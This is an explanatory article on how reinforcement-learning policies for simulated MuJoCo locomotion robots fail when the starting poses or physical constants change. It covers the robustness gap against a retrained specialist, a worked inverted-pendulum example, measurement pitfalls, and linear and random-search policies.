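# Brittleness of Continuous-Control Policies to Changed Start States and Physics

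## What are the standard locomotion tasks, and how narrow are they?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes it to engineers as optimal control of a system with unknown dynamics. In continuous control, the commands are real numbers, such as the torque at a knee, rather than moves from a fixed list. Much continuous-control research uses a few simulated robots that must hop, walk, run or swim forward. Policies trained on these robots reach high scores, but many let the robot fall when the starting pose or the physics changes slightly.

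### The decision problem

The robot's state at each time step is the positions and velocities of its parts. The policy is a function that maps what the robot senses to an action, which is a set of motor commands. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number that grows with forward speed. An episode is one run from a starting pose to the end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A learning algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the return. In the usual setting, it uses only the recorded states, actions and rewards, without the equations of motion.

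The standard formal description of a locomotion task is the Markov decision process. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, write it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function and a start-state distribution. The transition function determines the next state from the current state and action alone, which is what "Markov" means. The start-state distribution is the probability distribution over each episode's initial pose and velocity.

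For a simulated robot the transition function also depends on a list of physical constants, among them masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths. Write *φ* for that list, *ρ* for the start-state distribution and *π* for the policy. The expected return is then

$$J(\pi;\rho,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad s_0\sim\rho,\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{T}_\phi(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

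where *H* is the number of steps before the episode ends. Papers differ in the bookkeeping. Rajeswaran and colleagues divide the sum by its length, while Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the scores that people quote for these tasks are usually plain sums.

Training uses one start-state distribution *ρ*₀ and one setting of the constants *φ*₀, the nominal physics. An unusual starting pose changes the second argument, giving *J*(*π*; *ρ*′, *φ*₀), while a heavier torso or a more slippery floor changes the third, giving *J*(*π*; *ρ*₀, *φ*′). A push in mid-episode can mostly be treated as a change of starting pose. Once the outside force stops, the Markov property makes the rest of the episode equivalent to a shorter episode that starts in the state the push left the robot in.

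### The simulator and the six robots

Most of the tasks run on the physics engine MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact". According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, MuJoCo describes a body by its joint coordinates and finds contact forces by solving an optimization problem, a combination that earlier engines lacked. Roboti developed MuJoCo, and Google DeepMind bought the engine in 2021 and released its source code in 2022.

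MuJoCo simulations are deterministic, according to Google DeepMind's *Simulation* chapter in the same manual, so the same state and commands produce the same next state. All the variety in standard episodes therefore comes from the starting pose and any randomness the policy adds to its commands. Episodes can still differ, because training algorithms usually add such randomness to try out new actions, and because many physical systems amplify small differences exponentially. Two hops that begin a few millimetres apart can end up looking quite different, though both begin upright.

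The tasks first appeared in 2016 in OpenAI's Gym, a library that gives every task the same programming interface. The Farama Foundation now maintains Gym's successor, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes. The foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the robot models to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots, but notes that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them.

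Swimmer, the simplest body, is a chain of three links in a two-dimensional pool with viscous drag. The Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* page traces it to a PhD thesis by Rémi Coulom. Hopper is a single leg that moves in a vertical plane and consists of a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. Walker2d adds a second leg. HalfCheetah, a running animal with one front and one back leg, also moves in a vertical plane. Only Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions. Ant has four legs and is 75 cm tall, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page. Humanoid has arms, legs and a jointed waist.

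The policy receives joint angles, the body's height and tilt where the task has them, and the matching velocities. By default it does not receive the distance travelled, so distance alone does not change its actions. Ant's observations add 78 numbers for external forces on its parts, and Humanoid's add 303 numbers that include the mass and inertia of each body part. The observations for the other four robots do not include mass, friction or motor strength, so the policy can detect a heavier hopper torso, for example, only through the way the body moves.

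The reward at each step has up to four terms:

reward = survival bonus + *w*₁ × forward speed − *w*₂ × (squared size of the command) − contact penalty

Only Ant and Humanoid have the contact penalty. The weight on effort varies widely between tasks. In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* task, running all three motors at full torque subtracts 0.003 points a step, which is tiny compared with the survival bonus of 1. Running Ant's eight motors at full torque subtracts 4 points a step, more than its survival bonus.

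The survival bonus can make up a large share of the score. A hopper that stood still for a full episode of 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds) would collect about 1,000 points. The documentation lists 3,800 as the task's reward threshold, so a policy at that level gets roughly a quarter of its score from staying up and the rest from moving at about 2.8 metres per second. If the same policy hopped just as well but fell after 200 steps, it would score around 760. A low return on Hopper therefore mainly reflects an early fall. The bonus carries more weight in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* task, where it is 5 points a step and the robot would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from forward speed.

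### Reset noise and termination conditions

Each episode starts from one fixed pose plus a little random noise, called reset noise. A termination condition ends an episode early, for example when the torso drops below a set height. The table gives the default values in version 5, the current one, from the Farama Foundation's task pages, including *Walker2D* and *Half Cheetah*. Positions are in metres or radians, and velocities are in the same units per second.

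| Task | Motors | Readings | Reset noise | Episode ends early if | Survival bonus per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 8 | uniform, ±0.1 | never | none |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 17 | positions uniform, ±0.1; velocities normal, s.d. 0.1 | never | none |
| Hopper | 3 | 11 | uniform, ±0.005 | torso height not above 0.7, torso tilt reaches 0.2 either way, or another reading leaves ±100 | 1 |
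| Walker2d | 6 | 17 | uniform, ±0.005 | torso height outside 0.8–2.0, or tilt beyond 1 either way | 1 |
| Ant | 8 | 105 | positions uniform, ±0.1; velocities normal, s.d. 0.1 | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 | 1 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 348 | uniform, ±0.01 | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 | 5 |

(The general Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page describes the noise as Gaussian. The individual pages are more specific, and on them most of it is uniform. The difference matters a little, because uniform noise has a hard edge.)

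Every Hopper episode begins with the torso within 5 millimetres of the same height and every joint within 0.3 degrees of the same angle, so no training episode starts with even a one-degree lean. Under the default rules, an episode ends when the torso leans more than 11 degrees. The starting poses therefore cover a tiny fraction of the upright poses the task permits, and training never includes standing up from the ground. Walker2d's starting poses vary just as little, but it can lean up to 57 degrees before its episode ends.

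Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant have start-state noise twenty times as wide as Hopper's, but it still shifts each joint by less than 6 degrees. Swimmer also always starts facing within 6 degrees of the same direction.

Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid can fall, and a fall ends the episode. Ant has a broad four-legged base, and its termination rule checks only torso height, so the episode ends if Ant collapses or is thrown too high. HalfCheetah can land on its back, but the episode continues and it still earns reward for any forward motion. Swimmer cannot fall. The same weakness in a policy can therefore affect scores very differently across tasks, since it may end the episode early on Hopper but slow progress on HalfCheetah.

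Rajeswaran and colleagues, who worked with version 1 of the tasks, called both the start-state distribution and the termination conditions very narrow, and attributed this to a wish to shape the resulting behaviour. They also note that researchers in model-based control had used several of these robot bodies to test planners. A planner that recomputes its motion from the current state depends less on a varied set of starts. Reinforcement learning researchers then adopted the bodies and, in the view of Rajeswaran and colleagues, came to use an inappropriate notion of success with them. This criticism still applies to the current defaults, since the version histories on the task pages record no widening of the default noise.

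Other things did change between versions, and they matter when comparing scores across papers. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9. According to the Farama Foundation, this makes the right foot slide less and need more force to move. The "nominal physics" of Walker2d can therefore mean either of two settings, depending on the year of the paper. Before version 5, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also gave the survival bonus on steps where the robot already counted as fallen, and a bug in version 4 of Humanoid set the contact penalty to zero.

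Researchers can change all of these narrow defaults. In version 5, one setting widens the reset noise, another turns off the termination condition, and researchers can load an edited model file with different masses or friction. MuJoCo can also apply outside forces to any body part, for example to push a robot in mid-stride. The defaults matter because most training runs and most published scores use them.

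### Training methods

Four algorithms are common in experiments on these tasks. Two, TRPO and PPO, are policy-gradient methods. They run the current policy, estimate which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjust the policy's parameters to make those actions more likely.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, limits how much each update can change the policy. It caps the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies' action distributions. The paper proves that an idealized version of this procedure never lowers the expected return *J*(*π*; *ρ*₀, *φ*₀), but the guarantee covers only the start-state distribution *ρ*₀ and physics *φ*₀ used in training.

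PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), gets a similar effect with less computation. For each action, it takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band around 1. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes PPO as a variant of TRPO that replaces the hard constraint with a penalty or a clipped objective.

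TD3 and SAC are actor-critic methods. Both are off-policy, meaning they can reuse stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. The critic is a network that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy, and training moves it toward actions with high estimates. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. It uses the lower of two critics' estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate returns. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy that samples its actions from a probability distribution, and it adds a bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration. The Farama Foundation describes both methods as able to solve even the most complex MuJoCo tasks.

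These methods differ, but they all learn from the visited states, meaning the states a policy reaches during training, weighted by how often it reaches them. With the default settings, every training episode starts very close to one pose and runs under one set of physical constants.

### The same robots on other engines

Several important robustness studies did not use MuJoCo. PyBullet and Roboschool have their own versions of Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, built on the Bullet physics engine, and Reda and colleagues ran their experiments there. These robots share names with the Gym ones, but their observations differ (the PyBullet versions include whether each foot touches the ground) and so does the contact model, so scores from the two families are not comparable. By default, PyBullet draws each starting joint angle uniformly from ±0.1 radians, twenty times the range in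 Gym's Hopper. Reda and colleagues still describe the default starts in this kind of benchmark as nearly deterministic.

### What a high score leaves open

A benchmark score on any of these tasks estimates *J*(*π*; *ρ*₀, *φ*₀), the same quantity that training optimized. The standard test has no held-out starting poses or physical settings comparable to the held-out images used to test an image classifier. A policy that can balance from any recoverable pose and a policy that knows one gait from one pose can both score 3,800 on Hopper. Telling them apart requires changing *ρ* or *φ* and measuring again. Even then, a lower score is ambiguous, because a hopper with weaker motors may do worse even under the best policy that could be trained for it.

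## How can a brittle policy be told apart from a harder task?

Suppose a hopper policy scores 3,800 on the nominal physics and 1,500 with a heavier torso. To find out how much of the drop comes from a harder task rather than a poor policy, researchers can train a second policy directly on the heavier hopper. If the second policy scores 3,000, then 800 of the 2,300 lost points reflect the harder task. The other 1,500 reflect the first policy, because the second policy scores that much higher on the same hopper.

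### The robustness gap

Write *c* for a setting, meaning a start-state distribution together with a list of physical constants, and *c*₀ for the original setting. Let *π*₀ be the policy trained in *c*₀ and *π*_c the specialist trained in *c*. The total drop then splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi_0;c_0)-J(\pi_0;c)=\big[J(\pi_0;c_0)-J(\pi_c;c)\big]+\big[J(\pi_c;c)-J(\pi_0;c)\big]$$

A fixed policy's total drop in score is the sum of the change in difficulty and the robustness gap. The change in difficulty is the fixed policy's score in the original setting minus the score, in the changed setting, of a specialist trained for it. The robustness gap is the specialist's score in the changed setting minus the fixed policy's score there. If the specialist is badly trained, the change in difficulty is overestimated and the robustness gap is underestimated by the same amount, so the total drop stays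 the same.

Some published measures have no specialist term. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define generalization error as the total drop in average return from training starts to test starts. Leaving out the specialist matters little when both sets of starts come from the same distribution, since neither is harder on average. But they also tested a simulated throwing arm from much wider starts. When they multiplied the starting state by 100, the return of a policy trained on 100 random seeds fell from −49.7 to −58.9. Without a specialist to compare against, we can't tell how much of that drop any policy would have had.

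### A pendulum with an exact answer

For a simple enough robot, algebra can replace the specialist. Take a 1 kg point mass on top of a weightless 1 m rod, with a motor at the pivot that can supply at most 2 Nm of torque. Gross, Maywald and colleagues (2022), in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, give the equation of motion for such a pendulum. Without damping, and with sin *θ* replaced by *θ* (the linearized version, accurate for small leans), it is

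$$ml^2\ddot\theta = mgl\,\theta + u$$

Here *θ* is the lean from upright in radians, *m* the mass, *l* the rod length, *g* = 9.81 m/s² and *u* the torque. With no torque, the lean is the sum of a part that grows at the rate √(*g*/*l*) = 3.13 per second and a part that shrinks at the same rate.

The policy in this example is the one that returns the 1 kg pendulum to upright with the least effort, measured as squared torque added up over time. Belabbas and Chen (2025), in *On Infinite-horizon Minimum Energy Control*, prove that the least-effort feedback turns each growth rate into a decay rate of the same size and leaves the existing decay rates alone. Both rates therefore become −3.13, and matching coefficients gives a restoring torque of

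torque = 19.6 × angle + 6.26 × angular velocity

This is a linear policy with two weights. To see which masses it can stabilize, put it into the equation of motion for an arbitrary mass. The rates *κ* at which the lean grows or shrinks then solve

$$\kappa^2+\frac{6.26}{ml^2}\,\kappa+\left(\frac{19.6}{ml^2}-\frac{g}{l}\right)=0$$

Both rates are negative (or have negative real parts) exactly when both coefficients are positive. The first coefficient is always positive, but the second is positive only when 19.6 > *mgl*, which means a mass below 2 kg. At higher masses, gravity's pull grows faster with the lean than the policy's torque does.

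The torque limit sets a separate bound that applies to every policy. From rest at a lean *θ*, gravity pulls outward with a torque of *mglθ*. If this exceeds 2 Nm, the pendulum accelerates outward even at full torque, and gravity's advantage only increases as it leans further. No controller can recover from rest beyond

$$\theta_{\max}=\frac{\text{torque limit}}{mgl}$$

which is 0.204 rad (about 12 degrees) at 1 kg. Thomas, He and Sentis (2018), in *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits*, call the corresponding angle of their own pendulum a "point of no return".

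A 1.5 kg pendulum released from 0.15 rad would fall under any policy, because the largest recoverable angle at that mass is 0.136 rad. A 2.5 kg pendulum released from 0.05 rad also falls, even though it could have recovered from any angle up to 0.082 rad. Gravity exerts a torque of 1.23 Nm at the start, and the policy applies only 0.98 Nm, less than half of what the motor can supply. A policy with its weights tuned to 2.5 kg (49.1 and 15.7) would bring the pendulum back.

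In the table, a recovery scores 1 and a fall scores 0. At 1 kg the policy recovers from both starting leans, so the original score is 1 in every row.

| Mass | Lean at release | Limit for any policy | Specialist | Fixed policy | Change in difficulty | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | 0.05 rad | 0.136 rad | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.15 rad | 0.136 rad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 kg | 0.05 rad | 0.082 rad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

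The fixed policy's performance changes abruptly at 2 kg. Below that mass, it recovers from every state that any policy could recover from, so its gap in success is zero. (When it commands more than 2 Nm, the motor delivers 2 Nm, which is enough in any of these states.) Above 2 kg, it fails from almost every start, however small the lean. A test at 1.9 kg would not reveal this failure. Even a test at 2.1 kg could miss it if the episodes were short, because a pendulum released from 0.05 rad would take over four seconds to reach a state from which no policy could recover.

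Both calculations linearize the sine and count a fall as final. Linearizing hardly matters at these angles, because the 1 kg limit with the true sine is 0.205 rad. Counting a fall as final matters much more. In *Approximate Optimal Controller Synthesis for Cart-Poles and Quadrotors via Sums-of-Squares* (2023), a pendulum that can rotate fully swings itself back up from any starting state with only 1.8 Nm of torque, even though the peak gravity torque is 4.9 Nm. The recovery limit therefore applies only to tasks in which a fall ends the episode, as it does on Hopper.

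Guessing from a physical constant whether a change makes the task harder is also risky. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a very light, long pole is harder to balance on a cart. But Stein (2003) explains in a lecture on unstable systems that people find short sticks harder because the sticks fall faster than a human can react. Doubling the example's rod to 2 m halves the recoverable lean but also slows the fall, so it makes the task harder for a weak motor and easier for a slow controller.

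### When the specialist falls short

No such formula gives the limit for a hopper. Researchers who study legged robots call a state viable if at least one possible motion from it never ends in a fall. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) notes that few tools exist for finding viable states, and that engineers usually use simplified models instead. Simulation can map the states from which one controller succeeds. Gross and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated pendulums for each set of constants and counted how many settled upright within ten seconds. But such a map describes only that controller, and another might recover from more states.

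A trained specialist has the same weakness. When it succeeds, it proves that success is possible. When it fails, it proves nothing, because a better policy may exist that training did not find. Let *J*\*(*c*) be the best score any policy could reach in setting *c*. Then

$$\underbrace{J^*(c)-J(\pi_0;c)}_{\text{true gap}}=\underbrace{J(\pi_c;c)-J(\pi_0;c)}_{\text{measured gap}}+\underbrace{J^*(c)-J(\pi_c;c)}_{\text{specialist's shortfall}}$$

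The specialist's shortfall cannot be negative, so an undertrained specialist always makes the gap look too small and makes the task look harder by the same amount. If the heavy hopper's specialist had stopped training at 2,000 points, the measured gap would have been 500 instead of 1,500. The measured gap can even be negative. In Reda and colleagues' half-cheetah experiment, a policy trained on narrow starts scored 2,118 on wide starts, while the policy trained on wide starts scored 2,002.

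Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme example from a video game. They trained a specialist for each of five modified versions of the Atari game Amidar, in which the player fills in line segments on a board while avoiding enemies. Four specialists reached between 74% and 94% of the baseline score. The fifth, trained with some enemies removed, reached 14%. Removing enemies should make the game easier if anything, so this specialist was probably undertrained, and its score is a poor measure of that version's difficulty.

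The original policy can also score below what is achievable in its own setting. Packer and colleagues found that policies trained on varied physics sometimes did better on the default physics than policies trained only on the default physics. When the original score is too low, the first bracket understates how much harder the new setting is. The robustness gap is unaffected because it does not depend on the original score.

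A few simple safeguards reduce the shortfall, but they cannot show that it is zero. One is to give the specialist at least as much training and tuning as the original policy had, and to check that its learning curve has flattened. Another is to start some specialist runs from the original policy's parameters, and to use the original policy itself if no specialist beats it, which rules out a negative gap.

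### Return or success rate

Changing a robot's mass can change its reward even when it moves just as well. In the simulator Packer and colleagues used, a heavier torso changes the energy term in the reward but not the distance travelled. They give this as a reason to count successes, which they define for the hopper and half-cheetah as walking 20 metres.

In the pendulum example, each run starts at 0.05 rad and is scored by minus the total squared torque. The fixed policy scores −0.154 at 1 kg and −0.461 at 1.5 kg, so its total squared torque triples. The best possible policy at 1.5 kg scores −0.346. Of the 0.307 drop, 0.192 is a change in difficulty and 0.115 is a robustness gap. Measured by success rate, both parts are zero because the pendulum recovers in every run.

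Success rate is easier to interpret than return, but it doesn't show how efficiently a policy succeeds, and it depends on the experimenter's threshold for success. Return reflects efficiency, but also everything else in the reward. On Hopper, the survival bonus makes up much of the return, so also reporting the distance covered and the share of episodes that end in a fall would show which of the two changed.

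### Mean or worst case

A success rate averaged over many settings can include cases that no policy could solve. When the pendulum is released from rest at a random lean between −0.15 and 0.15 rad, the fixed policy always recovers at 1 kg. At 1.5 kg, the fixed policy and the best possible policy both recover 91% of the time, so the whole drop comes from the harder task. At 2.5 kg, the best possible policy recovers 54% of the time and the fixed policy practically never does, so 46 points of the drop come from the harder task and 54 from the gap between the two policies.

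At either of the heavier masses, every policy's worst result over the same leans is a fall, so the worst case cannot rank them. Benchmarks that score policies by their worst result risk the same problem. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) define robust reinforcement learning by performance in the worst environment of a given set, and provide six MuJoCo tasks with such sets. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports that its method performed poorly on Ant, and suggests that the range of physics was too wide, because the ant moves chaotically with almost no mass and friction. A low worst-case score there may reflect the choice of range as much as the policy. Reporting the largest robustness gap in the range, rather than the lowest score, would avoid this, but would require training a specialist for many settings.

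The same problem appears when every method fails. *GEM* (2026), which tests policies learned from recorded data, scaled the robots' masses and found that scores on a set of ant mazes fell to nearly zero for all methods. The paper calls the test uninformative for those mazes and does not treat the result as a failure of the algorithms. That seems right, but the result also doesn't show that the mazes became impossible, because no policy was retrained on the new masses.

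The comparison also depends on how the disturbances are chosen. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offers both random disturbances and an adversary that picks them to hurt the policy under test. An adversary tailored to that policy will usually find its weak points and not the specialist's. Unless the specialist also faces its own adversary, the difference between the two scores reflects both the robustness gap and the adversary's choice of target.

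### How many training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce quite different policies. Running more test episodes measures one policy more precisely, but does not show how much policies vary between training runs. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical of current practice. It trains each algorithm with five seeds, tests each policy on 20 episodes with different starts, and reports 95% intervals. It also takes its changes to Hopper's torso mass and friction from earlier work, to avoid choosing changes that favor its own method.

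Measuring the robustness gap as precisely as a single score takes more data, because the gap is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the specialist's average and the fixed policy's average each have a standard error of 200 points, and the training runs are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 283. A gap of 300 points would then be weak evidence of brittleness.

The comparison can use either the average specialist or the best one. The average shows what training in the new setting typically gains. The best run better indicates what is achievable, but luck tends to inflate the highest of ten noisy scores, so that run needs to be retested on fresh episodes.

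### Pushes and noisy actions

The force of a push tells little without its duration, the robot's mass and the moment of impact. A short push changes the pendulum's angular velocity, and whether it can recover depends on a combination of lean and velocity:

$$\left|\theta+\frac{\dot\theta}{\sqrt{g/l}}\right|<\frac{\text{torque limit}}{mgl}$$

Engineers use the same combination for walking robots, with the position of the centre of mass instead of the lean. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) calls it the capture point and uses it to decide when and where a pushed robot should step.

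An upright 1 kg pendulum can recover from a push that adds at most 0.64 rad/s. That limit falls to 0.33 rad/s if the pendulum leans 0.1 rad in the direction of the push, and rises to 0.95 rad/s if it leans 0.1 rad the other way. The same policy could therefore look sturdy or fragile depending only on when the push came. Chen and colleagues found that timing within the gait also affects recovery for a four-legged robot. For a fair test, the experimenter should spread the pushes over the whole stride and apply the same set to the specialist. They must also decide what "the same push" means when the mass changes, because an equal force over an equal time moves a heavier robot less.

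Action noise is easy to overlook. If a policy samples its commands, the experimenter can keep the sampling at test time or use only the average command. Packer and colleagues' policies sample from a Gaussian with a learned spread. Such noise reduces the motor's margin. A steady error of 0.5 Nm in the wrong direction would shrink the 1 kg pendulum's recoverable lean from 0.204 to 0.153 rad. If the fixed policy samples its commands and the specialist does not, part of the measured gap comes from the noise. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for muscle-driven simulated bodies, deliberately adds action noise as a disturbance. Its head-to-head comparison of two methods uses the same success conditions and the same size and distribution of disturbances within each task.

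### Whether the test state is reachable

A policy might be excused for failing in a state that it could never have met. Witty and colleagues offer one way to make this precise, which they applied to Amidar. They sort the possible states into three groups:

- **On-policy states** are those the trained policy itself reaches, with more than some small probability, from the normal starts.
- **Off-policy states** are those that some other policy would reach but this one does not.
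- **Unreachable states** are valid states that no policy reaches from the normal starts.

Witty and colleagues call good performance on these groups of states repetition, interpolation and extrapolation. Packer and colleagues instead use interpolation and extrapolation for physics inside and outside the training range. For Witty and colleagues, good performance requires both a return close to the best achievable from that state and an accurate estimate by the policy of its own return. The second requirement can be checked without a specialist policy, and their game-playing networks failed it, consistently overestimating their returns in off-policy and unreachable states. Accurate estimates would not have ruled out brittleness, however, because a network could correctly predict a fall that a better policy would have avoided.

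Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states by inserting 10 or 20 random actions, or by handing the network control partway through a game played by a person or another trained network. All of these methods except the human games are easy to apply to a hopper. To produce unreachable states, they edited the game, for example by filling in one line segment before play began. That edit cut one network's reward by a factor of ten, even though it left the board slightly closer to completion.

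Whether a state is reachable doesn't determine whether a policy can recover from it. For example, when the 1 kg pendulum leans at 0.25 rad and is moving outward at 0.3 rad/s, the motor could have brought it there from upright, but no policy can recover from this state. If it is instead swinging back at 0.3 rad/s, a good policy can bring it to rest, even though the motor could not have produced that state from upright and someone would have to place or push it there. Tests with pushes can therefore include unreachable states that a policy should reasonably be able to handle. *Explore-Go* (2024) later made a similar distinction between reachable and unreachable tests, based on whether the states an optimal policy would pass through in the test can be reached from the training starts.

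Changed physics does not fit into these groups. Witty and colleagues treat a change in how one state leads to the next as a separate problem, transfer learning. A heavier hopper can pass through the same on-policy poses and velocities as before and still need different torques in each.

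## Can a linear policy match a deep network on these tasks?

Two weights were enough to hold the pendulum upright. A linear policy for Hopper, which has three motors and eleven sensor readings, needs 33 weights and 3 constants. A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, a common size for these tasks, has about 5,100 weights and constants. By 2017 several algorithms could train networks to run and hop, and Rajeswaran and colleagues thought this work reflected a widespread belief that such movements need an expressive policy. They tested that belief by training much simpler policies on the same six robots.

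### Linear and random-feature policies

The linear policy is

$$a_t\sim\mathcal N(Ws_t+b,\;\sigma)$$

where *s_t* holds the sensor readings, *W* the weights, *b* the constants and *σ* the spread of the exploration noise. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *σ*. Without the noise, the policy gives its mean command, *Ws_t* + *b*.

The second policy, which Rajeswaran and colleagues call an RBF policy, first passes the readings through a set of random waves:

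$$y_t=\sin\big(Ps_t/\nu+\phi\big)$$

The sine acts on each entry separately, and each entry of *y_t* is one wave. The matrix *P* and the phases *φ* are random and stay fixed. The constant *ν*, roughly the average distance between two observations, sets how quickly the waves vary. The mean command is then *Wy_t* + *b*. This amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer frozen at random values. Unlike the linear policy, it can answer a ten-degree lean with something other than twice the correction for five degrees. (Sums of many such waves behave much like sums of bell-shaped bumps, known as radial basis functions, hence the name.)

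### The natural-gradient update

Both policies learned by the same method, a policy gradient with a corrected step. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates an advantage *Â_t*, which is how much better the rest of the episode went than it expected from that state. The plain policy gradient is

$$g=\frac1T\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t$$

where *θ* stands for all the adjustable numbers. For a linear policy with the same spread on every motor, the part of *g* that concerns the weights works out to

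$$g_W=\frac{1}{T\sigma^2}\sum_t \hat A_t\,(a_t-Ws_t-b)\,s_t^{\top}$$

If noise pushes a knee command above its mean and the episode then goes better than expected, the update changes the weights so that similar readings produce a higher knee command.

A plain step along *g* treats all parameters alike, although a small change in one weight can alter the commands far more than the same change in another. The Fisher matrix *F*, the average of ∇log *π* times its own transpose, measures this sensitivity. The natural gradient looks for the step Δ that gains the most reward while keeping Δᵀ*F*Δ below a limit *δ*. The solution is

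$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

For small steps, Δᵀ*F*Δ is twice the KL divergence between the old and new policies, so limiting it is nearly equivalent to TRPO's constraint. Rajeswaran and colleagues used *δ* = 0.05 on every task. An ordinary learning rate would have needed tuning for each task, because its proper size depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas *δ* has no units. They compared their policies with networks trained by TRPO because it was the algorithm most similar to their own, so the main intended difference is the form of the policy.

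### The 2017 scores

The table gives the final returns. "Sampled" means the policy kept its noise during the test.

| Task | Linear, sampled | Linear, mean | RBF, sampled | RBF, mean | Network (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 366 | 361 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,651 | 3,590 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,810 | 4,149 | 6,477 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 4,881 | 5,234 | 5,631 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
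| Ant | 3,980 | 4,607 | 4,297 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,440 | 6,237 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

With mean commands, the linear policy scores within 1% of the network on Hopper and Humanoid, but falls short by 6% on Walker2d, 8% on Ant and 14% on HalfCheetah. The RBF policy outscores the network on every task except Ant. The Humanoid scores are close even without the survival bonus, which is worth 5,000 points over a full episode. Subtracting it leaves the linear policy with about 1,440 points and the network with about 1,480.

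The comparison is less precise than it looks in the table. Rajeswaran and colleagues averaged their learning curves over three random seeds, and the table gives no spread. They took the network scores from the OpenAI Gym website as it stood on 24 February 2017, so other people had chosen the settings for those runs. Rajeswaran and colleagues add that they could train networks to match the published results. Action noise lowers the linear policy's score on Ant by 627 points, more than the 400-point gap between its mean-command score and the network's. With sampled commands, the RBF policy beats the network on three tasks instead of five.

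The Swimmer result probably reflects a poor training setup for the network. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) later reported that a PPO network scored 334 on a newer version of Swimmer, with a discount factor chosen to give more weight to distant rewards.

Linear policies did not always learn faster either. On Ant, the linear policy took 39,240 episodes to reach 90% of its final sampled score, and the network took 73,500 to reach the same score. On Walker2d, the linear policy took 36,840 episodes and the network only 14,250. Three seeds are enough to show that a linear policy can run, which was the point in dispute, but too few to rank policies that differ by a few hundred points.

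### Augmented random search

The natural gradient still needs an estimate of how much each action helped. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, dropped that as well. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), uses only the total return of each episode. The policy adds no noise to its commands, and all the trial and error happens in the weights:

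1. Start with a weight matrix *M* full of zeros.
2. Draw *N* random matrices *δ*₁, …, *δ_N* of the same shape, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
3. For each *δ_k*, run one episode with weights *M* + *νδ_k* and one with *M* − *νδ_k*, where *ν* is a small number. Record the two returns, *r_k*⁺ and *r_k*⁻.
4. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the best *b*.
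5. Move the weights toward the better side of each direction that remains:

$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^{+}-r_k^{-}\right)\delta_k$$

6. Update a running mean and standard deviation for every sensor reading. The policy subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation before it applies *M*.

Here *α* is the step size and *σ_R* is the standard deviation of the 2*b* returns in the update. Suppose two directions remain, with returns of 3,000 and 2,000 for the first and 1,500 and 1,700 for the second. The standard deviation of the four returns is 577, so *M* moves by *α*(0.87*δ*₁ − 0.17*δ*₂). Multiplying every reward by ten would leave this step unchanged.

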